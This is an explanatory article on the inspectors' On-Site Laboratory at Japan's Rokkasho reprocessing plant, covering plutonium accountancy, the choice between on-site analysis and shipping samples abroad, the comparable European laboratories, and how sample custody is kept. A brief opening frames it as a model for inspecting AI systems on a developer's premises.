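# The On-Site Safeguards Laboratory at Rokkasho, and What It Shows About Analysing AI Systems Inside the Host's Facility

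## What the laboratory is and why the plant needed one

The On-Site Laboratory (OSL) is a nuclear chemistry laboratory inside the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant, in Aomori Prefecture in northern Japan. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited (JNFL), a private company, runs the plant, but the laboratory serves the inspectors. Scientists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks civil nuclear programmes, work there with Japanese colleagues. They measure the uranium and plutonium in small samples from the plant's tanks and pipes, and inspectors use the results to check JNFL's own figures. Without the laboratory, inspectors would have to send those samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

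This work is part of what the IAEA calls safeguards, the measures it uses to check that nuclear material a country has declared as peaceful has not gone into weapons. The holder of an advanced AI model may be as unwilling to let it leave the building as a state is to let plutonium leave, so anyone who wants outsiders to inspect such models has reason to study an inspectors' laboratory on the inspected party's own site.

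### From fuel rods to liquid

A power reactor uses up only a small part of its fuel. According to a JNFL brochure, spent uranium fuel is roughly 93 to 95% non-fissile uranium, 1% uranium-235, 1% plutonium and 3 to 5% fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms. The plutonium forms in the reactor. A reprocessing plant recovers the uranium and plutonium so that they can go into new fuel.

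The fuel arrives in casks and waits in storage pools until it has cooled for more than four years, including time at the power station. Machines then shear the rods into short pieces, and acid dissolves the fuel inside, leaving the metal tubing. Chemical extraction removes the fission products, which are sealed into glass, and then separates the uranium from the plutonium. After purification, denitration turns the solutions into oxide powder. Plutonium is on its own during purification, but the operator at Rokkasho mixes uranium back in just before denitration, so the plutonium leaves the process only as a mixed oxide of the two metals (MOX).

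Until the shears cut up the spent fuel, the plutonium sits inside assemblies that have identity numbers and that a camera can follow across a pool. Afterwards it is in a liquid that moves through the plant. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), a review for the US Department of Energy, mentions hundreds of vessels under the operator's control system, of which the IAEA judged a little under 100 relevant to safeguards. Inspectors can't count a liquid as they count assemblies, so they calculate the mass of plutonium in a tank by multiplying the volume of solution by its concentration. Pressure gauges can track the volume around the clock, but an accurate concentration requires a sample and somebody to analyse it.

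### Who declares and who checks

Four parties share the work. JNFL operates the plant, and Japanese law requires it to keep and report accounts of its nuclear material. The state inspectorate is the Japan Safeguards Office (JSGO), which has been part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the regulator Japan set up after the Fukushima accident, since April 2013. The Nuclear Material Control Center (NMCC), a foundation dating from 1972 and funded mostly by the government, does much of the state's practical work. It checks the operators' accounting reports, carries out most state inspections on JSGO's instructions, and analyses samples. The IAEA has had the right to verify all nuclear material in Japan since a 1977 safeguards agreement.

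The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019) describes these roles and puts NMCC's staff at about 160 and its fiscal 2018 budget at 3.1 billion yen. Those figures also cover its offices in Tokyo and Tokai, so they are a poor guide to how many people the Rokkasho laboratory needs or what it costs to run.

Inspectors do not start from a blank sheet. The operator first declares how much material is where, the state passes that declaration on, and the IAEA tests it. The basic tool is a balance, much like a shopkeeper's stocktaking:

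material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

The result would be zero if the instruments were perfect and there were no theft. Real instruments always leave some remainder, so inspectors have to judge whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

However, a balance drawn up from the operator's figures alone can't reveal theft if the operator falsifies those figures. In a hypothetical plant where a tank holds 50 kg of plutonium per batch, the operator could understate the concentration by 1%, record 49.5 kg, and take half a kilogram from each batch further along the process. After 16 batches he would have 8 kg, and his books would balance. An inspector could detect this by analysing a separate sample from the same tank and finding a concentration 1% higher than declared, provided that the inspector's own error is well below 1%.

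Ehinger and Johnson advise that neither the operator nor the state should normally see the IAEA's verification data before the operator has made its declaration, because an operator who knew the inspectors' result could declare the same number.

### Eight kilograms in eight tonnes

The IAEA measures its task in significant quantities. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, and the IAEA sets it at 8 kg for plutonium. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, Rokkasho at full capacity would process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. That is about a thousand significant quantities, so a 0.1% error in the year's plutonium throughput would equal about one significant quantity.

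This problem did not arise at the smaller plants where the IAEA had gained its experience. The table compares Rokkasho with two of them, the German plant at Karlsruhe and the older Japanese plant at Tokai, using the capacities that Ehinger and Johnson give. The row for fiscal 2030 uses figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), which summarises JNFL's plan. The last column is simple division. The plutonium figure for Tokai is an estimate that assumes 1% of the fuel, the ratio at Karlsruhe.

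| Plant | Spent fuel per year | Plutonium per year | Error over a year that equals 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 30 t | about 0.3 t | 2.7% |
| Tokai | 100 t | about 1 t | 0.8% |
| Rokkasho, plan for fiscal 2030 | 400 t | 3.2 t | 0.25% |
| Rokkasho, design capacity | 800 t | about 8 t | 0.1% |

An error of 0.1% is still too large, because inspectors need to tell a real loss from an apparent one caused by measurement error. Suppose they will accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty and want to catch a missing 8 kg nineteen times out of twenty. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, and the 8 kg has to be another 1.645 above the threshold. The standard deviation of the year's balance can then be at most 8 ÷ 3.29, or 2.4 kg, which was 0.8% of the annual plutonium throughput at Karlsruhe but is only 0.03% at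 Rokkasho's design capacity.

Whether that is attainable depends on what sort of error one has. Imagine the 8 tonnes passing through in 100 batches of 80 kg, with an analysis good to 0.3% for each. If the errors are independent they partly cancel: each is 0.24 kg, and a hundred of them together come to 0.24 × √100, or 2.4 kg. If they all stem from one badly calibrated instrument they add up, to 24 kg, three bombs' worth by the IAEA's measure. Taking more samples shrinks the first sort of error and does nothing at all for the second, which only better methods and better reference materials can reduce. A plant of this size therefore calls for many analyses and for very accurate ones. (And this counts only what goes in; the measurements of what comes out bring errors of their own.)

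The inspectors also need measurement results within days. A balance closed once a year could reveal a theft many months late, so inspectors at Rokkasho verify the material in process about every ten days. If the plant ran 200 days a year, about 400 kg of plutonium would pass through in ten days of operation. A sudden loss of 8 kg would be 2% of that, which good measurements can detect. Short periods help much less against gradual theft. If the same 8 kg were taken evenly over the year's twenty periods, each loss would be 0.4 kg, or 0.1% of the plutonium passing through, the same fraction as in a yearly balance.

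### Why the accounts were not enough

Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA had always recognised that its measurements could not reliably detect, by statistics alone, the loss of one significant quantity from a commercial-scale plant. The best volume gauges at Rokkasho, fitted to the twelve most important vessels, reached an uncertainty of ±0.05% during commissioning. That is very good, but a constant error of that size would amount to 4 kg of plutonium over a year, even before adding any error in measuring concentration.

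Some plutonium also goes unmeasured. The liquid keeps moving in the tall extraction columns and in the evaporator that concentrates the plutonium solution, so JNFL built scale models of both to work out formulas for estimating their contents. The automatic sampling equipment cannot draw from many vessels at once, so the whole plant cannot be sampled at the same time. At Karlsruhe the IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, so the figures left out undissolved particles of fuel and any plutonium they carried. The amounts were certainly very small, but the case shows that a laboratory can analyse a filtered sample flawlessly and still give the wrong answer about the tank.

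The IAEA responded by adding measures that test whether the plant is running as the operator says it is. Inspectors follow the liquid levels in some 90 vessels and compare what leaves one tank with what reaches the next. More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems cover the route from the fuel pools to the product store, and inspectors can visit at short notice. A thief would have to falsify the declared concentration within the margin of the laboratory's analyses and also keep the tank levels and camera footage consistent with the false figure. The resulting probability of detection is hard to express as a single number, which is a real weakness compared with a purely statistical test. The laboratory's contribution is still fairly definite, because it limits how far an operator can misstate a concentration without the inspectors noticing.

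### Where the idea came from

Independent analysis at reprocessing plants began as a commercial precaution. When the IAEA first inspected such a plant, in 1969 at West Valley in New York State, its inspectors mostly watched the operator's staff take measurements and copied down the readings. The utilities that were the plant's customers sent their own agents to monitor the measurements, because their contracts with the operator guaranteed how much material it would recover and limited how much it might lose, and a good deal of money depended on the results. Over the years these contract monitors began taking diluted samples to outside laboratories. Ehinger and Johnson see this as the pattern that the IAEA later adopted, first by sending samples to Seibersdorf and eventually with the laboratory at Rokkasho.

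Analysis moved closer to the plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990. The Transuranium Institute, a nearby research laboratory, analysed the samples with IAEA inspectors taking part. At Tokai, which started up in 1978, the IAEA had almost no say in the plant's design, and the safeguards equipment it later tried to fit into the finished building turned out to be unusable or inadequate. Ehinger and Johnson include dedicated laboratory space for the inspectors, provided by the facility, among the requirements they draw from Tokai.

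Johnson and Ehinger (2010) recall in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* that when Japan decided in the 1980s to build a plant eight times the size of Tokai, the IAEA had no model to work from, and other governments doubted that it could cope. Between 1988 and 1992, a forum called LASCAR (Large Scale Reprocessing), funded largely by the Japanese government, studied how to safeguard such plants. It brought together more than 50 specialists from France, Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States, the IAEA and the European Commission. Among other things, they recommended an on-site analytical laboratory for the inspectors, to save the cost of shipping samples and to get results in time. Johnson and Ehinger add that some of the forum's proposals proved more expensive and technically harder than expected, though they do not single out the laboratory.

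The laboratory took more than a decade to build. In November 2004, staff of NMCC and Japan's science ministry reported in *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) that the laboratory was ready in one of the plant's buildings, with its instruments installed and being adjusted, and that NMCC was running functional and acceptance tests with IAEA staff. The goal was to meet the IAEA's International Target Values, a published list of the accuracy a competent laboratory should reach with each method. The IAEA and Japan have operated the laboratory jointly since 2005.

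### How much it has been used

IAEA (2012), a fact sheet on the agency's laboratories, reported that the Rokkasho laboratory handled around 80 samples a year and could handle 350 if the plant became fully operational. The plant was not in commercial operation at the time and still is not. The figures are old, and the second is a capacity rather than a forecast. The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf were then receiving about 600 samples of nuclear material a year, so Rokkasho at full load could have added more than half that number. At 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 350 samples would be about one for every 23 kg.

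Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May that JNFL had postponed the plant's completion 27 times. The current deadline is the end of March 2027. The government's spokesman said the deadline stood, while the governor of Aomori said completion "will definitely be delayed" again. According to JNFL's progress note of 28 July 2026, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026) ("Progress towards completion of the reprocessing plant"), the company was still assembling the supporting documents for its amended design application and carrying out inspections. It also planned to start treating the plant's existing solutions and liquid waste before completion instead of afterwards, which may bring the laboratory more work a little sooner.

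The laboratory's staff have practised on material from real spent fuel during the plant's test runs, but they have never had to keep up with a plant at full commercial load. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' summary of JNFL's plan, the plant would produce the first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and would still run at only half its design capacity in fiscal 2030.

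## Choosing between on-site analysis, shipment abroad and the operator's own laboratory

Inspectors can take a vial of solution from one of the plant's tanks to their own on-site laboratory, send it to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, or use the laboratory that the operator already runs to control its process. All three could use the same kinds of instrument, so the choice depends mostly on how long the result takes, what it costs and how far the inspectors can trust it. The table compares the options for a large plant. Its entries for the operator's laboratory are partly inference.

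| | Shipment to Seibersdorf | Inspectors' laboratory on site | Operator's laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Preparation, permits, flight and a queue; no published figure | Two days to a few days at the European laboratories | Probably similar to on site |
| Cost | Rises with every sample | Mostly fixed: building, instruments, staff | Little new building, but extra staff and security |
| Transport paperwork | For every consignment | Much less | None |
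| Sample | Small and dried | Larger, still liquid | Larger, still liquid |
| Waste | Collects in Austria | Can go back into the process | Can go back into the process |
| Chances to tamper | During preparation and on the journey | Mainly between tank and laboratory | At every stage, including the measurement |
| Independence | Highest | High if inspectors control the room and instruments | Lowest |

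### Flying a sample to Austria

Johnson and Ehinger mention the shipping procedure only in passing, but its outline is clear enough from the kind of material Seibersdorf receives. For a sample of dissolved spent fuel, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. A technician at the plant dilutes the sample. The solution still contains the fission products, so a vial straight from the tank is dangerous to handle. The technician weighs a small portion, adds acid and weighs it again; the ratio of the two weights is the dilution factor.
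2. The technician weighs out a little of the diluted solution and evaporates it to a dry residue, which can't leak in transit. At the older Tokai plant, a programme convened by the United States recommended another way of avoiding liquids: tiny resin beads that take up uranium and plutonium from the solution and can travel in its place.
3. Staff pack the residue for transport. International rules limit how much radioactivity a package may hold according to how well it would survive an accident.
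4. The operator and the inspectors complete the papers that the sample needs to leave Japan, travel by air and enter Austria.
5. Chemists at Seibersdorf dissolve the residue again and measure it.

Drying removes the very quantity the inspectors want, which is the concentration. What survives is a certain mass of plutonium, and the inspectors have to work backwards:

concentration in the tank = (plutonium in the residue ÷ mass of diluted solution dried) × dilution factor

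The answer therefore depends on weighings made at the plant days or weeks earlier. Suppose the record gives 0.500 g of solution when the technician dried only 0.495 g. The measured concentration would be 1% too low, and it would match the declaration of an operator who had understated the concentration by 1%. Chemists can correct for later losses by mixing a known amount of a rare isotope into the sample before drying it, but they still have to know how much solution they started with.

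Drying also rules out the quick X-ray measurement that inspectors can make directly on a liquid, and the small residue leaves less material for a second analysis if the first looks odd.

Nobody seems to have published how many days this takes. The IAEA wrote in its 2012 fact sheet that Seibersdorf reports its findings "promptly", and neither Ehinger and Johnson nor Johnson and Ehinger give a figure. At full capacity, over a 200-day year, Rokkasho would process about 40 kg of plutonium a day, so 80 kg would pass through during a two-day wait for a result and 840 kg during a three-week wait. In the three-week case, inspectors would also have carried out two more of their ten-day checks before learning the outcome of the first.

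Shipping samples abroad also leaves waste, which stays in Austria until somebody removes it. According to World Nuclear News' *Cooperative effort secures plutonium removal*, residue from about 15 years of samples had accumulated at Seibersdorf before the US National Nuclear Security Administration removed it, and American and IAEA specialists had worked for several years to arrange the transport.

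Shipment can hide a sample's origin from the analysts, an advantage that the lists of benefits for on-site laboratories leave out. The IAEA says that samples reach Seibersdorf in anonymous, bar-coded containers with a list of the analyses required, and that the scientists do not know which country they came from. An analyst inside the Rokkasho plant knows whose plutonium is in the vial. Shipment also takes the sample out of the host's reach, although only after the host's staff have helped to prepare it.

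JNFL considers shipment "not practical" for Rokkasho at full load because of the number of samples and the preparation each one needs (Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai, 2023, *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*). Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai work for JNFL, the plant's operator, whose staff would do much of the preparation, so they have a reason to dislike shipment. Even so, 350 samples a year would be roughly one every working day, and each would go through the steps above.

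### Borrowing the operator's laboratory

A plant like Rokkasho already has a capable laboratory because the operator needs one to run the process and account for its nuclear material. Using it would avoid most of the delay and nearly all of the building cost.

Relying on the operator's laboratory is a problem because the inspectors are there to check numbers that the same laboratory produces. If the operator calibrates the instruments, a 1% bias in the calibration would appear in both the declaration and the result meant to test it, so the two would agree. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, a 2019 guide for people who design and run such plants, accepts the operator's laboratory as a possible alternative, but says it requires additional security and authentication measures for both the samples and the measurements, as well as more of the facility's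 resources. Some of the money saved on construction therefore goes to securing the operator's equipment. At Rokkasho, the laboratory of the operator, JNFL, is the planned fallback for an emergency.

### What a laboratory on the site offers, and what it costs

Ehinger and Johnson and Johnson and Ehinger give the same list of benefits, divided between the two sides. For the inspectors:

- They have better control of their samples, with less chance of tampering.
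- They get timely results, equal in quality to those from Seibersdorf.
- They can analyse larger portions than the dried ones they would send abroad.
- They can return waste to the plant's process.
- They spend less on shipping.

For the operator:

- Its staff do less work preparing the inspectors' samples.
- It has much less shipping paperwork.
- It has less responsibility for handling the samples, and so fewer chances of a mishap.

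The inspected company, JNFL, also has reason to want the inspectors' laboratory on its premises. If samples were shipped abroad, JNFL would have to spare staff to dilute, dry and document them, and would share the blame if a vial broke. With the laboratory on site, it hands over a liquid sample and has little more to do. According to the IAEA guide, inspectors can also keep spare samples on site in case a question comes up later.

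The benefit for waste depends on the method of analysis. A sample that has only been X-rayed is chemically unchanged and can go back into a tank, but one that has been mixed with other substances may need separate treatment. Areva's *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* (2000) explained that the French laboratory's designers chose their techniques largely so that they could recycle untreated samples.

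An on-site laboratory reduces the chance of tampering in transit because the samples hardly travel. It is less clear that it reduces the chance of tampering in the laboratory itself, since the host owns the surrounding building, supplies the power and ventilation, and is there every night. The inspectors avoid a short period of risk in transit but accept a permanent risk on site, which benefits them only if they can control access to the room, the instruments and the software. Ehinger and Johnson list such control, along with an unbroken record of every sample and analysis, among the requirements for a laboratory that the IAEA shares with the state.

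Neither review quantifies the benefits, and both are even vaguer about the costs. Ehinger and Johnson warn that building and operating costs "can be extensive" and that the parties must settle early who pays for what. They add that someone must handle safety, training, quality control and secure reporting of the results, and this work continues even when no samples are arriving. The IAEA also warns that the commitment of money and staff may be large. No source gives a price for the Rokkasho laboratory, and the closest published figure comes from northern England.

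### The European laboratories at Sellafield and La Hague

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own safeguards inspectors, who work for the European Commission. Its treaty covers all civil nuclear material in the member states, including those with nuclear weapons, so European inspectors had to track the plutonium at two of the world's largest reprocessing plants, Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France.

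Until the on-site laboratory at Sellafield opened, Euratom sent most of its samples from the site to the Institute for Transuranium Elements in Karlsruhe, part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to CORDIS's *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as on-site laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield*. CORDIS is the Commission's research news service. Sellafield's large commercial plant, THORP, opened in 1994, and shipment continued for about five years after that, so shipping samples within Europe was clearly possible. Euratom's safeguards directorate had nonetheless accepted the principle of on-site analysis in the late 1980s, and an assessment in the early 1990s concluded that it should avoid transport because of the cost and time involved.

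The Sellafield laboratory opened on 13 October 1999 and the La Hague laboratory on 6 June 2000. (CORDIS gives no year for the Sellafield opening, but expected La Hague to follow early the next year.) Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory* put the capital cost of the Sellafield laboratory at £5.1 million and reported that results would be available within 48 hours and that total costs would fall. It gave neither the running costs nor the previous cost of shipping, so the claimed saving cannot be checked.

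Euratom, the plant's operator and the Karlsruhe institute had to reconcile their different working practices before the safety authorities would let the Sellafield laboratory open. At La Hague, the institute's scientists designed and installed the instruments, while a French engineering firm, helped by the plant's operator, built everything around them inside the operator's new analytical building. Inspectors who move into a host's facility will usually depend on the host to a similar extent.

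The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that two or three analysts from Karlsruhe travel to the laboratory at La Hague each week, on average for 45 weeks a year, and that the laboratory closed for only a few extra weeks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The analysts do the chemical preparation, measurements, quality control, maintenance and repairs. The Commission's energy directorate owns the laboratory, and its inspectors compare the results with the operator's declarations.

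| | Sellafield | La Hague |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 1999 | June 2000 |
| Capacity, samples a year | 1,000 | over 1,500 |
| Time to a result | within 48 hours | within a few days |
| Published capital cost | £5.1 million | none found |
| Samples analysed | no separate figure found | about 15,000 in just over two decades |

Fifteen thousand samples over some 23 years is about 650 a year, less than half of La Hague's stated capacity. With 90 to 135 analyst-weeks a year, each analyst-week yields five to seven finished samples, which is modest for specialists who travel across two countries to do the work. The number is presumably low because calibration, repairs and quality checks take about as long for a few samples as for many.

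In 2010 CORDIS's *JRC's on-site nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary* reported around 800 samples a year, apparently for both laboratories together, against roughly 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel reprocessed, or one sample per 2.5 tonnes. The 350 samples planned for Rokkasho's 800 tonnes would be one per 2.3 tonnes, so the IAEA's estimate for Japan looks reasonable given European experience. The Joint Research Centre also helped to set up the Rokkasho laboratory.

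The main published review, *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague* (Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues, 2010), is favourable. It reports that measurement accuracy improved from about 1% at the start to below 0.1%, and its list of advantages includes timeliness, reliable identification of samples, cost-effectiveness, less waste, less transport and the chance to repeat a measurement. The reviewers came largely from the organisations that run the laboratories. Outsiders can check the accuracy claim more easily than the others, because the laboratories regularly take part in comparisons with other laboratories, but it needs qualifying. The Joint Research Centre's more recent description gives an uncertainty of around 0.1% for the slow, precise method and only "better than 1%" for the X-ray method used for routine work, so even on site, an inspector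 who needs the more accurate result has to wait longer.

The laboratory at La Hague is still running, and the Joint Research Centre has been replacing its instruments. At Sellafield, ONR's *End of reprocessing at THORP, Sellafield* (2018) announced that THORP had finished reprocessing. The older Magnox plant next to it, Britain's last reprocessing plant, received its final load of spent fuel in 2019, and Britain left Euratom in January 2020. It is unclear what became of the Sellafield laboratory, but it had lost most of its purpose after about two decades.

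### When a laboratory pays

In purely financial terms the condition is simple. Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of the on-site laboratory, *s* the full cost of preparing, shipping and analysing one sample abroad, and *v* the extra cost of analysing one more sample on the site. With *N* samples a year, the laboratory is cheaper when

N × (s − v) > F

None of these values is public for Rokkasho. As an illustration, spreading Sellafield's £5.1 million over ten years and ignoring staff makes *F* £510,000 a year. At 1,000 samples a year, the laboratory pays for itself if it saves £510 per sample. The required saving rises to about £1,460 at 350 samples, Rokkasho's expected load, and to nearly £6,400 at the 80 or so samples that the IAEA reported in 2012. Including salaries would raise all of these figures considerably.

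An on-site laboratory can be justified even when it handles too few samples for the savings on shipping to cover its cost. If inspectors need a result before the next ten-day check, an early one is worth more to them than a late one from Austria, even if the late one costs less. This applies only if the plant is running. An inspectorate that builds the laboratory early, as the IAEA and Japan did, bears the fixed costs through every postponement and gets little of the benefit.

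Where Euratom currently analyses samples depends on the facility. It keeps a permanent laboratory at La Hague, which has a steady flow of samples. At the fuel factories in Västerås in Sweden and Juzbado in Spain, analysts from the Joint Research Centre bring their instruments when inspectors verify the plant's inventory, and take them home afterwards. Samples from other facilities go to Karlsruhe.

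Johnson and Ehinger say that the IAEA, the state and the operator will have to decide "on an individual basis" whether a future plant should have a laboratory for inspectors. They would consider the plant's distance from Vienna and Seibersdorf, the technical services available nearby, and whether the country has nuclear weapons. Ehinger and Johnson add the attitude of the national authorities, who in Japan were closely involved in every aspect of the design. Conditions at Rokkasho favoured an on-site laboratory because the plant is remote and very large, and Japan was willing to share the work. At Karlsruhe, which had far less fuel and an institute close by, inspectors could manage without one.

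## Taking a sample and keeping custody of it

A result from the OSL is useful only if the liquid in the vial came from the tank named in the record. Inspectors call the evidence for this "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record showing that nobody has swapped or altered an item since they last verified it. The solutions at Rokkasho are too radioactive for a chemist to fill a vial and carry it to the laboratory by hand, so the operator's machines fill the vials by remote control and a pneumatic tube carries them away. Inspectors have to rely on those machines and never see the samples being taken. IAEA testing in October 1990 had already established that samples need protection at every stage, as Franssen, Islam and colleagues reported in *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Safeguards Samples* (1992).

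### From the schedule to the laboratory

The IAEA and the state inspectorate first give JNFL a sampling schedule. The inspectors decide what to sample, but the operator gives the command to start each sampling.

The container is a polyethylene vial with the air pumped out, closed by a septum, a thin seal that a needle can pierce. An outer cartridge holds the vial during transport, and the two together are called a "sample jug". The inspectors have their own feeding machine, loaded with their own jugs. When JNFL gives the command, the machine releases a jug into a network of aluminium pipes, where it travels at 20 metres a second. Two-, three- and six-way switches steer it to its destination.

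That destination is one of 23 sampling benches spread over six of the plant's buildings. Each bench serves up to 24 vessels and has 24 sampling heads, each with a needle. The needle for the chosen vessel pierces the septum, and the vacuum in the vial draws in the solution. The jug then travels to the OSL in the plant's AH building.

Twenty-three benches with 24 heads each allow at most 552 connections, far more than the 90 or so vessels that matter to the inspectors, and the others serve the operator. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014) mentions thousands of samples going through JNFL's own laboratory, so the 350 a year that the inspectors' laboratory could handle would probably be a small part of the total.

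### How inspectors kept custody before

The inspectors were trying to move away from the arrangement at the older plant at Tokai. The operator drew samples there in a "blister", a heavily shielded cell with remote manipulators, with an inspector taking part. A pneumatic tube carried the vials to the operator's laboratory, where the operator's staff prepared them for shipment to Seibersdorf.

The flight lasted only a few seconds. According to Franssen and colleagues, who describe the usual procedure at reprocessing plants, a sample could then wait many hours for treatment. Drying took between 15 minutes and several hours, and the dried sample might stay in a safe for several weeks until there were enough others, or enough paperwork, for a shipment. The whole interval between sampling and arrival at Seibersdorf ran from a few days to months. (This is the nearest thing to a published figure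 for the delay that shipment causes, though it dates from the early 1990s and does not concern Rokkasho.)

To account for the sample during all that time, an inspector usually stood and watched it, accompanied by a state inspector and a member of the operator's staff. Video cameras could replace some of the watching, but *Sample Vial Secure Container*, by Baumann of Sandia National Laboratories, describes both methods as cumbersome. Sandia, an American government research centre, had designed a single-use container for Tokai that would show visible evidence of tampering, to replace the operator's usual carrier in the pneumatic tube. It had also considered paper, plastic and heat-shrinkable seals, but they would have been hard to apply with manipulators inside the blister. Sandia sent the IAEA 80 containers, with three photographs of each, for a British laboratory to test, and expected to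 correct any weaknesses before full production.

A sealed container of this kind protects the sample wherever it goes, until someone opens it to begin the chemistry. If that happens in the operator's laboratory, the inspectors have to watch the sample again. At Rokkasho the jug goes straight to the inspectors' own laboratory, so the long waits and the chemical preparation take place in rooms they control. They still have to watch the journey, which takes seconds each way, and the time at the bench.

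### What ASAS adds

The IAEA developed the Automatic Sampling Authentication System (ASAS) to cover that remaining stretch. JNFL owns the sampling equipment, which the two inspectorates modified and use jointly. ASAS works without an inspector present, which matters at a plant as remote as Rokkasho. The IAEA's experience at Tokai shows why it preferred to have such a system from the start. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the agency looked into fitting unattended sampling to the existing plant there and concluded that the work would be too intrusive and expensive.

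JNFL has passage detectors along the pipes, each with a light beam and a sensor that registers when a jug breaks the beam. The operator uses them to check that jugs take the right route and to deal safely with any that get stuck. An inspector could also use them to track a jug, but they belong to the company being inspected, so the inspectorates installed their own detectors at strategic points in the network and kept control of them. Like any shared system at the plant, this one also needs its data protected.

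The inspectors' detectors track the empty jug from the feeding machine to the bench and the full jug from the bench to the OSL, recording the flight time of each leg. They also distinguish jugs arriving at the OSL from jugs going to the operator's laboratory, which uses the same network.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the bench is 300 metres of pipe from both the feeding machine and the OSL, and that filling takes two minutes. At 20 metres a second, each flight takes about 15 seconds. The real distances, filling times and detector positions may be quite different.

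| Invented case | Flight to the bench | Flight back | What the inspectors see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sampling | 15 s | 15 s | Both legs match earlier flights |
| Jug sent to a bench 400 m away | 20 s | 20 s | Five extra seconds each way, and a signal from the wrong bench |
| Jug stops for 40 s on the way back | 15 s | 55 s | The right route but a long delay |
| Jug goes to the operator's laboratory | 15 s | No arrival at the OSL | A signal on the operator's branch instead |

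None of the irregular cases would show that anyone had acted in bad faith. A jug can jam, which is one reason the operator has detectors, or somebody may have entered the wrong destination. Whatever the cause, the gap in the record means the inspectors can no longer vouch for that sample. The natural remedy is to take another while the same solution is still in the tank. If the solution has already left, they have lost the measurement.

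A normal flight time of fifteen seconds over a 300 m route shows that a jug took the usual path at the usual speed, but gives no information about the quality of the liquid inside. The next table therefore separates the parts of the argument that rest on ASAS from those that need other checks.

| Inspectors need to know that... | What ASAS contributes | What other checks contribute |
|---|---|---|
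| the vial is their own | Their own feeding machine, and tracking out and back | Control of the empty vials before loading |
| the jug took the declared route | Flight times and passage records | Inspection of the pipes for undeclared connections |
| the right vessel filled it | Assurance that sampling points still connect to their declared benches | Tracing of pipes during construction, comparison of densities |
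| the tank was well mixed | Nothing | Mixing time, density readings, observation by inspectors |
| the vial represents the tank | Nothing | Rinsing of the sampling line, comparison of densities, prevention of evaporation |

### Whether it was the right vessel

A passage detector on the pipe can show which bench a jug reached, but a bench may serve 24 vessels, and the detector alone cannot show which needle filled the vial. Ehinger and Johnson state that ASAS gives assurance that the correct vessel is being sampled, but they do not explain how.

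The pipe from a tank to its sampling needle is a fixed part of the building, so once inspectors have traced it, they need only check that nobody has altered it since. When IAEA inspectors verify a plant's design, they examine the sampling systems and the transfer lines to the laboratory. At Rokkasho they traced and documented the critical pipe runs, and they rechecked a random selection of the shielded cells just before JNFL permanently closed them. Franssen and colleagues write that inspectors must also confirm that a transport pipe has no additional connections, and must return later to look for modifications.

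Now that the cells are closed, inspectors could in theory re-examine the pipes that are still reachable, but Ehinger and Johnson expect this to be very difficult. A laser scanner that the Joint Research Centre developed for the plant can record the shape of a room full of pipes and reveal any change at a second scan, but in 2009 it still needed modification before it could be used in contaminated areas. ASAS is valuable here because it can confirm that a sampling point is still connected to its declared bench without anyone going in.

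The density of the sample offers a modest further check on which tank it came from. Gauges in the tank measure the density of the solution, the laboratory can measure the density of the sample, and the two should agree. A mismatch could mean that the sample came from a different vessel, but a match is weaker evidence that it came from the right one, because two tanks may hold nearly the same solution.

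### Whether the liquid was mixed

A sample from a badly mixed tank may not represent the tank's contents, even if the record of its custody from tank to laboratory is perfect. If heavier solution has settled near the bottom, a sample taken there will have a higher concentration of plutonium than the tank as a whole, and every later measurement of that sample will carry the same error.

According to Franssen and colleagues, operators prepare a tank by stirring the liquid, pumping it round or blowing air through it for a time that tests during the plant's commissioning showed to be sufficient. In a modern plant they can then take a series of density readings, and they treat the solution as uniform when consecutive readings agree within a preset limit.

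The readings come from dip tubes, thin pipes that release air bubbles at different depths. Pushing out a bubble takes more pressure the deeper the end of the tube is, and the difference between two tubes gives the density of the liquid between them:

density = pressure difference ÷ (9.81 × vertical distance between the tube ends)

If the ends are half a metre apart and the pressure difference is 6,870 pascals, the density is 6,870 ÷ (9.81 × 0.5), or about 1,400 kg per cubic metre. If the tank is unevenly mixed, the measured density will drift as mixing continues.

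Density is a good indicator of whether the dissolved fuel is well mixed, but a poor measure of how much plutonium it contains. Spent fuel contains roughly a hundred times as much uranium as plutonium, so the density of the solution depends almost entirely on the uranium and the acid. A 1% error in the plutonium content would hardly change it.

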